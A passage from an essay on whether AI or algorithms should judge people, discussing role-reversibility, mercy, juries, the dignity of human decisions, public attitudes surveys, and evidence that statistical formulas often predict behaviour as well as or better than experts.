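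Henderson (2019), in *Should Robots Prosecute and Defend?*, accuses a critic of robot lawyers of "speciesism", meaning a preference for human decisions merely because they are human. But he argues that a machine judge would have to be capable of the thought "there but for the grace of God go I", and that if this takes consciousness, the machine needs consciousness. He adds that if human consciousness turns out to be a kind of fiction, it is enough for the machine to share the fiction.

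So role-reversibility still depends partly on whether the judge can feel. If a court could switch off a robot for burglary but the robot didn't mind being off, it would have nothing to fear from the law. Pasquale reads the principle this way too, and objects that a robot cannot experience punishment as a person does. The two requirements still differ, because a cold-hearted human judge meets the requirement of role-reversibility and a compassionate machine that no court could prosecute does not.

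### Who counts as a judge, and what accuracy is worth

Henderson also asks which jobs in a criminal court involve judging. A defence lawyer works only for the client, so he sees no democratic reason why a machine shouldn't do the job. He also sees good reasons to use one, since many poor defendants get lawyers with far too many cases, and some have no lawyer at their bail hearing. American prosecutors, by contrast, decide whom to charge, and almost nobody can review a decision not to charge. Robert Jackson, later a Supreme Court justice, said in 1940 that the prosecutor had more control over life, liberty and reputation than anyone else in America. Henderson concludes that a prosecutor is a preliminary judge and jury, and that the condition should apply to the job.

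The same reasoning should apply to screening software, which can settle a case before an official judge sees it. For prosecutions, Henderson suggests requiring both a human prosecutor and a machine to approve a charge. The prosecutor could then still let someone go, and the machine could also block a bad prosecution.

Role-reversibility is a reason to keep a human prosecutor, he writes, but the gains from a machine might outweigh it, and he leans very tentatively towards thinking they would. He is more comfortable with this because a human judge or jury would still give the verdict. The same trade-off arises for verdicts. If, to use invented numbers, juries would convict 40 innocent people and a machine would convict 10 in the same number of trials, keeping juries would send 30 more innocent people to prison so that citizens could go on judging one another. Brennan-Marquez and Henderson don't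 say how many wrongful convictions self-government would justify, so their principle gives a reason to keep juries but can't settle such a case.

### Could a machine serve the same ends?

In *Role-Reversible Judgments and Related Democratic Objections to AI Judges*, published the year before his thought experiment about the Martian judge, Ebrahimi Afrouzi (2023) replied that role-reversibility is a formal ideal. It describes how a system should arrange its roles, and that arrangement is valuable because it serves further, substantive ends. Human judges can't achieve those ends without it, so he accepts that democracy requires it of them. With AI judges, people might be able to secure the same ends in some other way. He still opposes AI judges, for the reason the Martian example illustrates.

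A simpler rule works the same way. Courts bar jurors from a relative's trial to keep the jury impartial. Software has no relatives, and nobody would call it unfit to judge for that reason.

How well Ebrahimi Afrouzi's reply succeeds depends on which purpose the requirement is meant to serve. One purpose is restraint. A ruler who is exempt from a harsh law may enforce it cruelly or bend it to help friends, and being subject to the same law discourages both. Software has no friends to help and gains nothing from being exempt, and a court can test it for harshness before using it. On this point the reply looks right, provided somebody watches the people who set the software up, since they may want to help their own friends.

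Sparks and Jayaram (2022) argue in *Rule by Automation* that automated decisions can make citizens more equal, because a claimant who depends on an official's discretion is to that extent in the official's power. On this view, a monarch is objectionable because one person's will rules another's, and a machine that applies public rules needn't have a will of its own. A welfare claimant who has had to keep a caseworker happy may well find this persuasive. But people set the machine's rules, and if an agency can quietly change a threshold, the claimant is still subject to somebody's discretion and no longer knows whose.

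Self-government is the hardest end to achieve by other means. Constitutional AI is Anthropic's method of training a model to follow a written list of principles, and *Public Constitutional AI* (2024) proposes that the public help write them. The paper argues that AI systems can't take part in the exchange between a community and its law that makes the law legitimate, and it offers public participation as a remedy. But citizens already help make the law by electing legislators, and serving on juries lets them apply it too. If applying the law to one another is part of self-government, a machine can't do that part for them, even if it might decide cases better.

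Someone can accept that and still doubt how much it matters, since most people never sit on a jury and many of those called try to get out of it.

### Mercy

In *Role-Reversibility, AI, and Equitable Justice*, Henderson and Brennan-Marquez (2023) answered Ebrahimi Afrouzi by naming a purpose that they think machines cannot serve. They argue that judges who might have been in the defendant's place are readier to show mercy, that a humane legal system depends on mercy, and that mercy cannot be automated even in principle.

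UConn School of Law's *Mercy, Justice and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) summarises a February 2026 lecture in which Brennan-Marquez argued that justice concerns what people deserve, whereas mercy is by definition undeserved and legal rules can't fully explain it. One can turn this distinction into an argument against automation. If a court programs its software to suspend the sentence of any first offender who is nursing a sick parent, such an offender is entitled to a suspended sentence, so granting it isn't mercy. Adding more conditions creates more entitlements. If the software instead spares one offender in a hundred at random, it is running a lottery, which isn't mercy either.

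Like Véliz's point about missing exceptions, this argument works better against software that follows a list of conditions than against a language model, which can recommend leniency for reasons not on any list. To rule out the language model too, one has to say that mercy depends on who gives it. Only a creditor, or someone acting for the creditor, can forgive a debt, and perhaps only the community that has a right to punish can give up that right. But communities can act through agents. When President Carter pardoned Vietnam draft evaders in 1977, a clerk with a list, or a computer, could have worked out who was covered. The mercy was in Carter's decision to grant the pardon. This suggests that people must decide to be merciful, but it doesn't show that they must judge every case. The summary of the 2026 lecture also makes a weaker claim than the 2023 article, namely that mercy will be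 "far harder to automate".

The link between mercy and role-reversibility is also looser than it sounds. Seneca, one of the philosophers Henderson and Brennan-Marquez draw on, wrote his treatise on mercy for the emperor Nero, whom no subject could put on trial. Merlin CCC's *Seneca on Clemency, or Mercy* (2023) points out that the treatise's opening arguments are less about the goodness of mercy than about how it would make Nero more honoured and better obeyed. A ruler can plainly be merciful without being exposed to judgment. This doesn't refute Henderson and Brennan-Marquez, who claim only that role-reversibility facilitates mercy.

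### Does mercy treat like cases unequally?

Critics of mercy have an older complaint about a judge who spares one of two men with the same record who stole the same amount in the same circumstances. If the men did differ in some relevant way, the judge owed the spared man the lighter sentence, and it was justice. If they didn't, the judge treated the other man worse for no reason. *Mercy in Context* (Gray, 2024) collects several versions of this complaint. Jeffrie Murphy called mercy a vice, born of dangerous sentimentality. Dan Markel thought it broke a norm of fair dealing towards both offender and victim, and Ross Harrison was among those who held that criminal courts can't show mercy without contradicting their own logic. Gray lists as many defenders, including Martha Nussbaum and Antony Duff.

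A court acts for everyone, including the second man, and owes him an explanation. A defender can reply that he got exactly what he deserved and so has no grievance. That reply would be enough for a private creditor, who may forgive one debtor and not another, but not for a court.

Bloom's complaint that empathy favours people like us also applies to unequal mercy. Role-reversibility means that a juror could have been in any defendant's place, but it doesn't ensure that she can imagine being each defendant equally well.

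Some indirect evidence comes from Harris County, Texas, where magistrates decide whether people charged with minor offences go free before trial. *Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?* (2026) trained a separate statistical model on each magistrate's decisions to see which facts predicted them, then compared how magistrates treated similar cases. In some cases, they treated similar defendants substantially differently. Some of that difference may have been due to mercy, some to things said at the hearing but not recorded in the court's data, and some to chance. A defendant who stayed in jail couldn't have known which. Bail is also supposed to depend on the risk of releasing someone, not on what they deserve, so these hearings are at best a rough guide to mercy in sentencing.

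The second thief's complaint is a problem for Henderson and Brennan-Marquez. If a judge can give reasons for leniency that would also hold in the next case, mercy is easy to defend, but a machine could probably apply those reasons too. If there are no such reasons, a machine couldn't reproduce the leniency, but the complaint is then at its most serious.

One response is to value mercy as a check on laws that are too severe. Henderson (2025), in *In Defense of Pardons*, defends presidential pardons on roughly these grounds. He admits that it is awkward for a believer in role-reversibility to let one powerful person overrule everyone else, and he expects ugly results. He still supports pardons because people are prone to anger and their courts will punish too much. If the law gives both thieves ten years when two would be fair, sparing one does some good, though changing the law would be better.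 On this view, mercy is a remedy for bad punishment, and a machine that flagged every excessive sentence might provide more of it than a president who reads a handful of petitions.

A court that adopted machines might also stop noticing what it had lost. In *Developing Artificially Intelligent Justice*, Re and Solow-Niederman predict that AI will shift people's values away from "equitable justice", meaning discretionary moral judgment, and towards "codified justice". People used to consistent machines may come to see a judge's mercy as mere inconsistency.

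### The weight of a guilty verdict

Sonali Chakravarti, a professor of government at Wesleyan University who studies juries, makes a different case for them. Her May 2026 article in The Conversation starts from the film *Mercy*, in which an AI judge gives the accused a "guilt score" of 97.5% and 90 minutes to lower it to 92% or die. She objects to the idea that a score could be a verdict. She says an AI tool accounts for how much uncertainty there is, whereas jurors must attend to what kind of doubt they have, and whether it calls for more discussion or means that the evidence falls short.

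If a blurred film shows 19 of 20 boys robbing a market stall while the other looks on, and the police catch one of the 20, the chance that he is guilty is 95%. But a jury that convicted him on that basis would have to convict all 20, including the one who did nothing. A witness who recognised his face might be no more than 95% reliable, but her evidence would at least be about him, and jurors could question it.

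Machines may be able to make this distinction. In October 2025, the University of North Carolina's law school held a mock trial, based on a real case, with three AI systems as the jury. According to UNC's *AI jury finds teen not guilty* (2025), one of them, Grok, first described itself as "torn", and the systems changed their positions as they deliberated. All three acquitted the teenage defendant because the evidence showed that he was there but not that he shared the others' criminal intent. In the real case, a judge sitting without a jury had quickly convicted him, and an appeal court upheld the conviction. One staged trial doesn't show which verdict was right, and a lone judge's decision is little evidence of how human juries decide. But the systems' stated doubt was about the kind of evidence, and they didn't treat the defendant's presence as a percentage of guilt.

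Chakravarti's other point is harder to answer with an experiment. She thinks jurors should feel the weight of possibly punishing an innocent person, and that by convicting they show they are willing to answer for the punishment. Grok had nothing to lose by being wrong, even if it called itself torn. She draws on the legal historian James Whitman, who traced the rule of reasonable doubt to medieval Christians who feared making a judgment that belonged to God. By the 1700s, courts had turned that hesitation into a formula.

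This history can also be used to argue against Chakravarti. If the rule began as comfort for frightened jurors, a judge that feels no fear doesn't need it for that purpose, and the accused needs only the high standard of proof that came with it. Whitman also says that unanimity lets twelve people share the moral burden, so each carries less of it. Still, a person who dreads convicting the innocent has a motive to recheck the evidence, and a defendant might reasonably want to be tried by someone with that motive. Chakravarti gives no evidence on whether anxious jurors make fewer mistakes than calm ones.

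### Hard cases

Role-reversibility depends on what it means to say that a judge "could" be judged in turn. The reading that best fits the argument is that the same rules apply to the judge now and would decide her claim if she lost her money. This includes a judge from a rich family who will almost certainly never claim housing benefit, but excludes a monarch. A looser reading, on which it is enough that the judge could have been born poor, would include the monarch too, since a monarch could have been born a peasant. A stricter reading, on which the judge must face a realistic risk of poverty, would make most judges unfit to hear most benefit claims. Even the best reading gives thin protection, because a rule can apply to everyone and still burden only the poor, as in Anatole France's example of a law that forbids rich and poor alike to sleep under bridges.

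The table applies this reading to other cases, assuming that the person deciding is an adult citizen.

| Decision | Could the judge face it? | Could the person judged have made it? |
|---|---|---|
| Adult citizen tried for theft by a jury | Yes | Yes, unless barred from juries |
| Child charged with robbery | Not now, but once | Not yet |
| Foreign visitor charged with theft | Yes | No |
| Foreigner facing deportation | No | No |
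| Company charged with pollution | Only its managers' part | No |
| Application for a loan | Yes | Yes, by working for the lender |

Children are the easier exception to explain, because the roles change over a lifetime. Every judge was once a child, and most children will become eligible for jury service. But some adults with severe mental disabilities will never be able to judge anyone. Nobody thinks this makes their trials undemocratic, which suggests that it matters more that the judge is subject to the law than that the defendant is eligible to judge.

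Deportation is a much harder case for this argument, because a citizen who rules on it can never be deported from her own country, and the foreigner she rules on has no part in governing that country. Either the argument makes every immigration court illegitimate, or it applies only to decisions that citizens make about one another. On the narrower reading, it gives no reason to keep machines away from asylum claims, where a mistake can be fatal. Other reasons may apply there, such as an asylum seeker's interest in being heard by a person, but they don't depend on whether the judge could be judged in turn.

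To qualify as a judge of people, a machine would have to be answerable under the same laws as people. Being liable to some penalty is not enough, since companies are artificial and can be defendants, yet nobody concludes that they should serve on juries. When only companies are in dispute, little seems lost if the judge couldn't be in their position, so the condition gives little reason to object to software deciding a contract claim between two building companies.

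Loan officers can easily be judged in turn, since they have mortgages too, but it is doubtful that this requirement applies to lending. Brennan-Marquez and Henderson derive it from democracy, and a bank that turns down a customer isn't exercising the power of the people. The requirement therefore gives little reason to oppose automatic credit decisions, although a refusal can do more damage than a small criminal fine.

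### Courts that already fail

The case for role-reversibility is clearest for adult citizens tried by a jury, but they are a small minority of those convicted in the United States. Most convictions there follow a guilty plea, often after bargaining with a prosecutor, so no jury hears the evidence. Federal courts and many states bar people with serious convictions from juries, so defendants with a record often could not have served as jurors themselves. Jurors also have less room for mercy than the theory suggests. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, complains that judges tell jurors to decide only the facts and not to consider the punishment, and that courts dismiss would-be jurors who sympathise with acquitting on grounds of conscience.

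Henderson accepts much of this. In his essay on pardons, he calls American criminal justice "woefully non-role-reversible", and he would presumably reform it before automating it. Until someone does, what we lose by using a machine depends on what it replaces. Letting software replace juries would end one of the few occasions on which ordinary citizens exercise the state's power over each other. A man who would otherwise plead guilty without seeing a jury has much less to lose, and most of that lies in the prosecutor's choice to charge him.

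## Does being judged by a machine wrong a person even if the decision is right?

A judge who convicts a burglar by tossing a coin wrongs him, even if he is guilty and gets the sentence he deserves. So a court owes people more than the correct result. Many people feel that a machine would also leave out something they are owed, even if it based its decision on the evidence.

Suppose software refuses the woman who lost her housing benefit because she was too ashamed to open her post, and the refusal is correct because shame is not a good enough excuse under the law. She might still complain that it treated her as a data point, that nobody listened to her, that nobody takes responsibility for the reasons in the letter, or that nobody considered whether her case was different. People often use the word "dignity" for all these complaints without distinguishing them. The American law professor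 Aziz Huq (2020), in *A Right to a Human Decision*, distrusts the word unless a fuller theory gives it a definite meaning, and cites a survey that found US Supreme Court justices using it in five senses.

Each complaint counts against machines in particular only if a human official would have given her what the machine didn't, and officials with heavy caseloads often wouldn't have.

### Being treated as a data point

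Geddes (2022), in *The Death of the Legal Subject*, contrasts courts, which have traditionally earned trust by examining a person closely, with predictive algorithms, which rely on patterns in a population. If software gives the woman a 70% chance of missing her next interview, it would give the same figure to anyone with the same entries in their file. Even if the figure is accurate, nobody has considered her as an individual.

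A human who decides about someone can see her as a person, and has to live with what the decision does to her. This matters most when the decision is to kill. Christof Heyns, then the UN's expert on unlawful killings, reported to the Human Rights Council in 2013 on weapons that would select and attack people without further human intervention. He granted that such weapons would not kill out of revenge or panic, and considered whether they might save lives overall. But he asked whether letting a machine decide whom to kill might be wrong in itself, and so unjustifiable however well the machine performed. He thought that a person should deliberate before taking a life and accept responsibility for it, and that a machine can do neither and has no life of its own to lose.

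In October 2026, Pope Leo XIV told AI scientists that decisions about life, freedom and the use of force must stay under human oversight, according to Catholic World News. His statement covers prison as well as war, but oversight is a looser requirement than the one Heyns had in mind, because a commander who sets a weapon's rules and watches it work is overseeing it without deciding on each death.

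People can also treat one another as objects. Huq cites a 2006 ruling in which Germany's Constitutional Court struck down a law that let the state shoot down a hijacked plane in some circumstances. The court held that the law treated people as objects and took away their rights, even though a government minister would have given the order. An artillery crew firing at coordinates may never see the people it kills, and an official with ten minutes for each benefit file knows most claimants only as entries on a form. The official might still notice something in the file and wonder about the person behind it, but a tight schedule makes that less likely.

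Heyns's argument is also weaker away from the battlefield, because an office can restore a benefit and pay the arrears, but nobody can reverse a killing. Someone could agree with him about weapons and still let software refuse housing benefit. Huq, who is sceptical of most arguments for human decisions, sees a practical case for keeping people in control of armed drones. If involving people limits how often a state uses lethal force, without seriously harming its war effort, the state may have a duty to keep them involved.

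### Not being heard

The woman may want to explain about the letters because it could change the result, or because she wants someone to know. Software can give her a chance to change the result if her explanation could affect its decision, but it can't make her heard if that requires another person to take in what she said.

*'It's Reducing a Human Being to a Percentage'* (2018), by the computer scientist Reuben Binns and colleagues, adapted a standard questionnaire about fair treatment to decisions made by software. The original asks whether people could express their views and feelings during the procedure. In early testing, people found such questions hard to interpret, partly because the cases were hypothetical and partly because the questions assumed they were dealing with a human, so the researchers dropped them.

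Huq doubts that the law values being heard for its own sake as much as people suppose. Most criminal defendants speak through lawyers, and those who represent themselves have to follow rules they may not understand. He infers that the law mainly protects a defendant's choice of who speaks for them. He admits that he may have no complete answer to the legal theorist T.R.S. Allan, who holds that the law has a moral claim on citizens' allegiance because it lets them take part as responsible equals. But Huq doesn't find the idea compelling as a general rule.

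A woman can talk to a human caseworker and still hardly be heard, if the caseworker is typing and has five minutes before the next appointment. Software could let her take all evening to write her account and would miss nothing in it. The software may serve her better if she mainly wants her full story to count, but if she wants someone to acknowledge it, both the software and the caseworker may fall short.

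*The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions* (Ji, 2026) is mostly about how AI shapes people's plans for their own lives, but it makes a useful criticism of research on human oversight. That research examines whether the judge, doctor or caseworker still exercises sound judgment when using AI. Ji thinks it should also examine whether the person being judged has room to understand, question and reshape the decision.

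Recourse, an existing remedy, tells people what would have to change for them to get a different answer. Ji objects that it usually starts too late, after someone else has set the target. A self-employed borrower might learn that another £200 a month in regular income would get her the loan, but she would have no say in whether regular income is a fair test for someone with her kind of work. Ji suggests that institutions keep records of the assumptions behind a recommendation and give people chances to revisit the recommendation. Neither requires a human to decide the case. But to challenge the test itself, the borrower needs to reach someone who can change it, and a loan officer usually can't.

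### Reasons that nobody holds

Nevada planned a system for disputed unemployment claims that gives people a hearing but may not give them any person's reasons for the decision. According to AUSPUBLAW's *Reason Giving Without Reasoners* (2025), software reads the hearing transcript and the evidence and drafts a recommendation with its own analysis. At least one human referee reviews the draft and, if they agree, signs and issues it. Otherwise the referee revises it and the department investigates the discrepancy. Nevada aimed to cut the time for a ruling from three hours to five minutes.

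A claimant refused under this system would get a letter with reasons and a human signature. The reasons might be good, but a referee can't read a long transcript in five minutes, so perhaps nobody has worked out whether the evidence supports them.

It matters whether someone holds the reasons for a decision, partly because the claimant can question that person. The legal scholar Frederick Schauer, whom Huq quotes, described giving reasons as a way of respecting people and opening a conversation with them. A person who gives reasons is also committed to them. A referee who rules that shame is no excuse has to say the same to the next claimant or explain the difference. And if she finds she can't justify the decision she was about to make, she has to make a different one.

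On a demanding view of judging, reasoning is part of the decision itself, so whoever decides must also give the justification. Wittgenstein's distinction between following a rule and merely behaving in accordance with it supports this view. A judge that only predicts rulings, like Ebrahimi Afrouzi's Martian, behaves in accordance with the law without following it.

The demanding view fairly describes what judges are supposed to do now. But lawmakers could change that role, and the description alone doesn't show that a claimant who gets a correct decision is worse off without a judge in that role. Software can also provide some of the benefits. A claimant can ask it questions, and an office can check whether it applies the same ground to the next case. In Nowak's design for humanitarian aid, an official who has checked the weights behind a household's rank and agrees with them can honestly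 give them as her own reasons when the household asks about its rank.

Huq answers that machine decisions do rest on human reasons, supplied earlier when people chose what the software should predict, which data to train it on and which facts to count. He adds that officials often give no reasons, as when police stop someone in the street or the US Supreme Court declines to hear an appeal.

The designers' reasons may be enough for a decision that only applies fixed criteria, such as an income limit. They explain much less about whether this woman's shame was a good excuse, because the designers had never heard of her. Huq's examples of unexplained decisions don't help much either, because when the Supreme Court turns down an appeal, it usually leaves in place a lower court's judgment that did give reasons.

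### Not being considered as an individual

Binns (2022), in *Human Judgment in algorithmic loops*, argues that individual justice needs human judgment. Individual justice means assessing each case on its own merits, without comparing it to earlier cases or generalising from them. *On the Apparent Conflict Between Individual and Group Fairness* (2019) traces the idea to Aristotle, who said that like cases should be treated alike but also saw that human behaviour doesn't always fit general rules. German lawyers call it *Einzelfallgerechtigkeit*, justice in the particular case. A person working alongside an algorithm may serve individual justice by considering information the algorithm doesn't use, including mitigating circumstances.

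Software that learned from past cases can't judge without generalising from them, and people probably can't either. An official who accepts the woman's excuse has to believe that it would excuse anyone in the same position, and draws her own understanding of shame from people she has known. But the official can notice a fact that no rule mentions and ask whether it matters. A scoring tool with a fixed list of inputs can't do this, but a language model sometimes can, so "individual" consideration in this weaker sense no longer separates people from all machines.

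*The Right to be an Exception to a Data-Driven Rule* (2022) argues that decision-makers owe a duty of care to the people they judge. Before imposing a harm on someone because of a rule drawn from data, they must have good enough grounds to think that the rule fits that person, and the worse the harm, the stronger the grounds must be. Suppose a parole board keeps a man in prison because his risk score is high. Although nobody can find out whether he would have committed another crime during those years, people can find out whether the board made a serious effort to check that the score fitted him. If it didn't, it wronged him, even if he would have offended again.

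That is a clear example of a correct decision that wrongs someone, but it doesn't show that he was owed a human decision. The duty applies to a person using a score as well as to a machine, and the parole board in the example could be made up entirely of people.

Officials who work from a score may also stop looking at individuals. Britain's Home Office used a "streaming tool" to sort visa applications by risk before officials decided them. The Justice Gap's *Price and prejudice* reports an inspector's concern that the applications were not being judged on their individual merits.

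Binns also sees drawbacks in human judgment. It can make decisions less consistent, and offices may not give it to everyone equally. If an office reserves careful attention for people who appeal, people who write confident letters will get more of it. The woman with the unopened post is unlikely to appeal, since she may never learn that she could.

### A tested decision instead of a human one

European law already recognised the right to a human decision when Huq argued against it, and according to *The right to human decision*, governments with jurisdiction over most of the world's people have now endorsed it in some form. Huq considered high-volume state decisions, such as those on welfare and bail, and asked whether accuracy, participation, reason-giving, individual treatment or effects on society could justify the right. He concluded that none justified a general right. He suggested that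 people may instead be owed a "well-calibrated machine decision", from a system that is built on sound data and meets standards of due process, privacy and equality.

The hardest case for Huq is that of Catherine Taylor, an Arkansas woman whose story the data scientist Cathy O'Neil has told. Taylor was refused federal housing assistance after an automated background check wrongly flagged her, and only "one conscientious human being" took the trouble to find the mistake. Huq gives several reasons not to conclude from her case that everyone should be able to turn to a person.

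1. A mistake doesn't by itself show that the system wronged her. Criminal courts accept that even a high standard of proof will let through some wrongful convictions. The better test is whether the system was a bad one.
2. Human reviewers correct some mistakes and make others. In 2005 the Supreme Court freed federal judges from binding sentencing guidelines, which worked like a simple algorithm. Differences between judges' sentences then rose sharply, almost doubling in some places, and some studies found that racial disparities grew too.
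3. Letting only refused applicants appeal doesn't solve this. Some will be Catherine Taylors, but others, whom Huq calls Elizabeth Taylors, will have been correctly refused and will tell the reviewer a false story. Each one who succeeds may take a benefit that a needier person could have had.
4. When the law lists exactly which facts count, a claimant who brings other facts to a human gains nothing.
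5. When the software ignores something that should count, the state should add it for everyone. Rescuing only the people who complain may delay the repair.

He also argues that dignity can count in favor of machines. A claimant in a welfare office may have to describe her failings to a powerful stranger, who ranks her in a hurry and may dislike her. An impersonal machine would spare her that. Some patients would tell a chatbot more than they would tell a doctor for the same reason.

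Jonathan Sumption, a retired justice of the UK Supreme Court, takes almost the opposite view. In the Daily Telegraph in June 2026, he accepted that AI can help judges with large volumes of material but said it cannot empathise with people's "failings and their follies". According to Scottish Legal News' *Lord Sumption warns AI should never replace human judges*, he considers a judge's impressions and moral and emotional responses an important part of the work, which "can never be impersonal".

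Sumption and Huq have different settings in mind, so each could be right about his own. Sumption's judge has time to form an impression of the person in court. Huq is describing mass systems, where a claimant may fear an official's quick impression.

Huq's list is strongest against people who assume that adding a human improves the results. It is less convincing about whether a correct decision can still wrong someone, because much of it compares error totals, and the coin-tossing judge shows that results are not all that matters. When Huq discusses participation and reasons directly, he often replies that states don't provide them now. He says, for instance, that an untrained defendant finds a criminal court as baffling as any algorithm. That is true, but it is equally a reason to explain courts better.

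Taylor's case also shows a gap in Huq's proposal. Even an excellent system will sometimes have the wrong record for someone, and telling her that it works well overall won't get her a home. Someone or something has to be able to correct her file. Huq accepts that reviewing individual cases might help find faults in the system, so his own view gives a reason to keep some review.

In *AI, Algorithms, and Awful Humans*, Solove and Matsumi (2023) object to a wider set of arguments that start from how badly people decide. They say such arguments overlook the special emotional and moral considerations in decisions about humans. Huq partly agrees, and excludes from his argument decisions with an ethical element, which he thought machines could not make effectively then or in the foreseeable future. He was writing before language models could produce reasoned opinions on such questions. If they come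 to do this well, his argument will cover many more cases than he intended, perhaps including the unopened letters. Otherwise, even his view will leave much of the work of courts to people.

### The cost of waiting for a person

People who insist on a human decision may have to wait for one. Cary Coglianese, a law professor who largely agrees with Huq, writes in *A Right to a Better Decision* (The Regulatory Review) that some claimants in administrative systems wait years. He thinks many people would prefer an automated system to a human one that keeps them waiting or gives their case little attention.

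To illustrate the scale of Nevada's target with invented numbers, suppose ten referees each spend 36 hours a week on rulings and have 4,320 claims in the queue. They would need 36 weeks to clear it at three hours a ruling, but only one week at five minutes a ruling. The last claimant in the slower queue would wait 35 weeks longer for a decision, and if she was entitled to the money, she may have lost her home by then.

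But the hours saved are hours a referee would have spent listening, thinking about the reasons and looking for anything unusual. Unless the state hires more referees, respecting one claimant's dignity by giving her that attention makes everyone behind her wait longer.

The office could also let software approve clear cases immediately and leave possible refusals to people, since someone who gets her benefit at once seldom minds that no human heard her case. Referees would spend their time on the claimants with the most to complain about. Huq's warning about wrongly reversed refusals still applies, and software would wrongly approve some claims too, so the office would have to decide how many mistaken payments it could accept in exchange.

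Another option is to let people choose. When the legal commentator David Lat wrote *AI Can Assist Human Judges, But It Can’t Replace Them (Yet)*, he was still waiting for a trial over a traffic ticket he had received in January. He writes that he would have accepted an immediate ruling from a "judge-bot", and he suggests pilots in minor cases where both sides consent and can appeal to a human judge. Lat says he had little to lose. A family about to be evicted has little real choice between a machine today and a person next year, and an office could push people towards the machine simply by letting the queue for a person grow.

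### What people say when asked

In nine studies reported in *People are averse to machines making moral decisions* (2018), Yochanan Bigman and Kurt Gray found that people disliked machines making moral decisions in driving, law, medicine and war, partly because they believed that machines cannot fully think or feel. The dislike remained even when the decision turned out well, so these experiments are among the most relevant to whether a right decision can still wrong someone. Limiting the machine to giving advice was one of the more promising ways to reduce the dislike.

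In two experiments reported in *Having Your Day in Robot Court* (2022), Benjamin Chen, Alexander Stremitzer and Kevin Tobia found that people rated proceedings before a human judge as fairer than the same proceedings before an AI judge. The gap shrank when the AI judge held a hearing and gave a decision people could understand. An AI judge that did both could seem about as fair as a human judge who did neither. The gap seemed to have more to do with doubts about the AI judge's accuracy and thoroughness than with whether the person had a say or felt understood. If so, much of it might disappear once people believed the machine was accurate.

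In the 2018 study with the adapted questionnaire, people said they worried about arbitrary decisions, generalisation and indignity, much as they might with human officials. The researchers found no style of explanation that was clearly best. The style mattered mainly when the same person could compare several.

The most recent figures come from *People can change, and patterns can be broken* (Bosri, Lorimer and colleagues, 2026). Between April and August 2025, the researchers surveyed 777 people in the United States, giving each person one of four scenarios. Participants rated how acceptable it was for people, and for an automated system, to make the assessment. The table shows the share who found each at least somewhat acceptable.

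| Scenario | Human acceptable | Automated system acceptable | Reliable preference for the human? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Job application | 75.8% | 44.3% | Yes, large |
| Mortgage | 72.5% | 46.2% | Yes, large |
| Prison sentence | 45.7% | 32.9% | Yes, small |
| Health insurance | 49% | 48% | No |

How much people dislike automated decisions depends on what is being decided, and the dislike isn't always strongest when the stakes are highest. The gap in acceptability between human and machine was much smaller for prison sentences than for jobs, mainly because fewer than half found even the human acceptable for prison sentences. For insurance, people hardly distinguished between the two.

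Participants who preferred humans often said a person could see beyond the numbers. Some mentioned immigrants and gig workers who have had no chance to build a long credit history. The study's title quotes a participant in the prison scenario who objected to predictions based on someone's past. One participant thought that "any final decision made by a machine is a bad decision". Others preferred the automated system because it would feel no hostility towards a prisoner, or because they expected it to treat everyone equally.

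Many of these answers are predictions that the software will misjudge people. Participants were not asked to assume that the decision was correct, so the results can't separate that worry from a belief that being judged by a machine wrongs people even when the decision is right. The software in the scenarios estimated a risk, such as the chance of reoffending, which is closer to scoring than to judging a whole case. Participants came from an online survey panel, and about two-thirds had a degree.

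Sumption predicted that people will accept a decision against them less readily from a machine than from a human. The survey results for jobs and mortgages fit that prediction, but respondents were considering hypothetical cases. Someone who has just lost a real case might react differently to either kind of judge.

### How much should these preferences count?

Someone who is humiliated by a machine's refusal is harmed, even if she is mistaken about what the machine did. Courts also depend on losing parties accepting their rulings. Officials therefore have some reason to respect a widespread preference for human judges, whether or not philosophers can justify it.

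But a preference can't show that an arrangement is just. When Bosri and colleagues asked people to trade fairness against accuracy, 80% of those in the prison scenario chose more accurate systems even though these would be moderately or strongly biased towards one group. This doesn't show that biased sentencing is fair. A majority's preference for human judges needs the same scrutiny, and the part that rests on a belief about accuracy should change if that belief proves false.

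Huq suspects that what remains may be little more than "an aesthetic preference", and that children who grow up with machine decisions will find them ordinary. He may be right about the children, but they could still have lost something, since people can also get used to being treated badly. A man's complaint that a parole board took too little care over his case would be just as sound if he had never expected better.

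Respecting a preference for human judgment can also hurt people who don't share it. Huq describes how, in 2018, Flint, Michigan, gave up a highly effective machine-learning tool for finding defective water pipes. Under pressure from residents, the city went back to human judgment and found far fewer. Those decisions were about pipes, but they harmed the households whose defective pipes stayed in the ground.

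A person's wishes about her own case deserve more weight than her opinion of how the state should treat everyone else. If she would rather wait for a human to decide, and her waiting doesn't delay anyone in greater need, the office has good reason to let her. It should show the same respect to someone who asks for the machine because she would rather not explain her debts to a stranger.

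## Do machines judge people more accurately than people do?

Many people who prefer human judges to machines expect the humans to make fewer mistakes. Researchers have tested that belief since the 1920s by comparing how accurately experts and simple formulas predict the same people's behavior. The formulas have usually been at least as accurate. These studies test prediction, which is only one part of most consequential decisions.

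### Meehl and the formulas

In *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* (1954), the American psychologist Paul Meehl reviewed the early contests between two methods of combining facts about a person. In the clinical method, an expert thinks the facts over and forms an opinion, perhaps after talking to colleagues. In the statistical method, someone puts the facts into a formula or looks them up in a table, and anyone else who did so would get the same answer. The formula can use an expert's impression, such as that a patient is withdrawn, if the expert records it as a rating.

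The oldest comparison between statistical and human predictions was about parole. In 1928 the sociologist Ernest Burgess reported on 3,000 men paroled from Illinois prisons. He counted how many of 21 factors, such as age and previous offences, were in each man's favour, weighting them equally. Only one of the 68 men with at least 16 favourable factors offended again, compared with 19 of the 25 men with fewer than five, according to Recht (2025), in *The Actuary's Final Word on Algorithmic Decision Making*. Prison psychiatrists were slightly better than the count at predicting which men would succeed but much worse at predicting which would fail, and they left many cases undecided.

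That last comparison comes from *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures* (Grove and Meehl, 1996), which also describes a 1943 study that compared counsellors with a formula at predicting students' first-year college grades. The counsellors had test results, a personality inventory and an eight-page form about each student's life, and they interviewed every student. The formula used only an aptitude score and school grades. It did about as well as the counsellors for women and better for men. By 1954 there were about 20 such studies, and the formula equalled or beat the experts in all of them.

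*Clinical versus mechanical prediction* (Grove, Zald and colleagues, 2000) pooled 136 studies that compared experts' predictions with those of formulas, on matters of health and behaviour from medical diagnosis to parole violations. The formulas were about 10% more accurate on average. By Grove and Meehl's count, the formulas did clearly better in 64 studies, the experts did clearly better in eight, and the two were roughly equal in the other 64. A "clear" difference was about as large as the difference between 50% and 60% correct.

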